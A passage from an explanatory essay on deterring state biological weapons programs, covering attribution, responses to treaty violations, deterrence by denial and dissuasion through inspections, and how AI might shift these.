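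He also thinks victims differ in how much proof they need. The United States could retaliate based on secret intelligence that convinced only its own government. A weaker country would have to persuade allies or the UN, which requires evidence it can share. Disinformation makes persuading them harder, so a technique that satisfies scientists may still not lead to consequences for the attacker.

Attribution can discourage an attacker even if it is unreliable. A government that wants to stay hidden has to spend money to avoid identification and may have to accept a less effective weapon. It also cannot know how good its victim's methods are, or whether future scientists will identify it. Gregory Lewis calls this "deterrence by difficulty". AI could improve forensic analysis, but it might also help attackers, and he thinks it is unclear which side has the lasting advantage.

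He expects better intelligence about secret programs to deter more than attribution would, because it could also discourage a government that planned to reveal its weapon once it was ready. But this requires intelligence services to find small programs, which they have rarely done.

### What happens after a violation?

In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published the article "After Detection—What?" He thought governments worried too much about catching violators and too little about what to do afterward. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in weapons law, writes in the NTI collection that Iklé's question is still unanswered for biology. Few countries say how they would respond to a biological attack, so a government considering one has to guess the penalty from other cases and may underestimate it.

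The chemical weapons cases are discouraging. The Security Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but its mandate ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal. Yassif and colleagues therefore want responses that no single state can block, such as coordinated sanctions. One model is a partnership of 40 states and the European Union that shares information about people involved in chemical attacks. Moodie Muldowney adds that national courts or a special tribunal could prosecute individuals.

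The threat of prosecution might influence the people who start or run programs, because it would place more of *L* on them personally. The threat would be weak while their own government remained in power, but a scientist early in their career might have to consider whether a later government would allow a trial.

### Should governments rely on defences?

Some analysts want to discourage biological attacks by making them fail, a strategy called deterrence by denial. If a country could detect an outbreak quickly and protect its people with vaccines and drugs, an attacker would gain little, so the weapon's value, *B*, would fall. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official, and Christine Parthemore argued for this strategy in 2021.

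Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the strategy could encourage the programs it is meant to prevent. A credible defence needs rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, drug companies that can adapt quickly, good coordination and a cooperative public. COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked these, even though it developed a vaccine in record time. BioWatch, an American network of sensors for detecting biological attacks, was still producing false alarms after two decades. She argues that officials who claim the country is ready when it isn't may invite an attack. Rivals might also mistake a large military defence program for an offensive one.

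Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence that official statements can create interest in biological weapons comes from al-Qaeda. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999 that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make and hard to defend against. This is good evidence about how public warnings affected one terrorist group, which never got beyond exploring the idea, but weaker evidence that poor defences tempt governments. Even an imperfect vaccine could also save many lives and make an attack less valuable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports better preparation for outbreaks, but wants a civilian health agency to run it for the public's benefit.

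She prefers a strategy of dissuasion, which tries to stop a government from developing the weapon. Officials would stress how often past programs failed, and BWC members would adopt inspections even if these were very imperfect. A government that expects inspectors may stop its work, move it or destroy material. Biological agents are fragile, and a team that breaks up can lose skills it never wrote down. Inspections could therefore lower *p*, the chance of success, and raise *C*, the cost, even if they never exposed a program. The effect on small teams is uncertain, because they have less equipment to move but may depend more on each member.

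AI could undermine dissuasion, the other half of this strategy, which works only if governments believe that a program will probably fail. The long record of failure is currently a good reason to believe this. But if AI helped a government's scientists overcome problems that had defeated earlier programs, their results would be better evidence of a program's chances than any foreign official's warning, and the government might have those results before anyone outside did.
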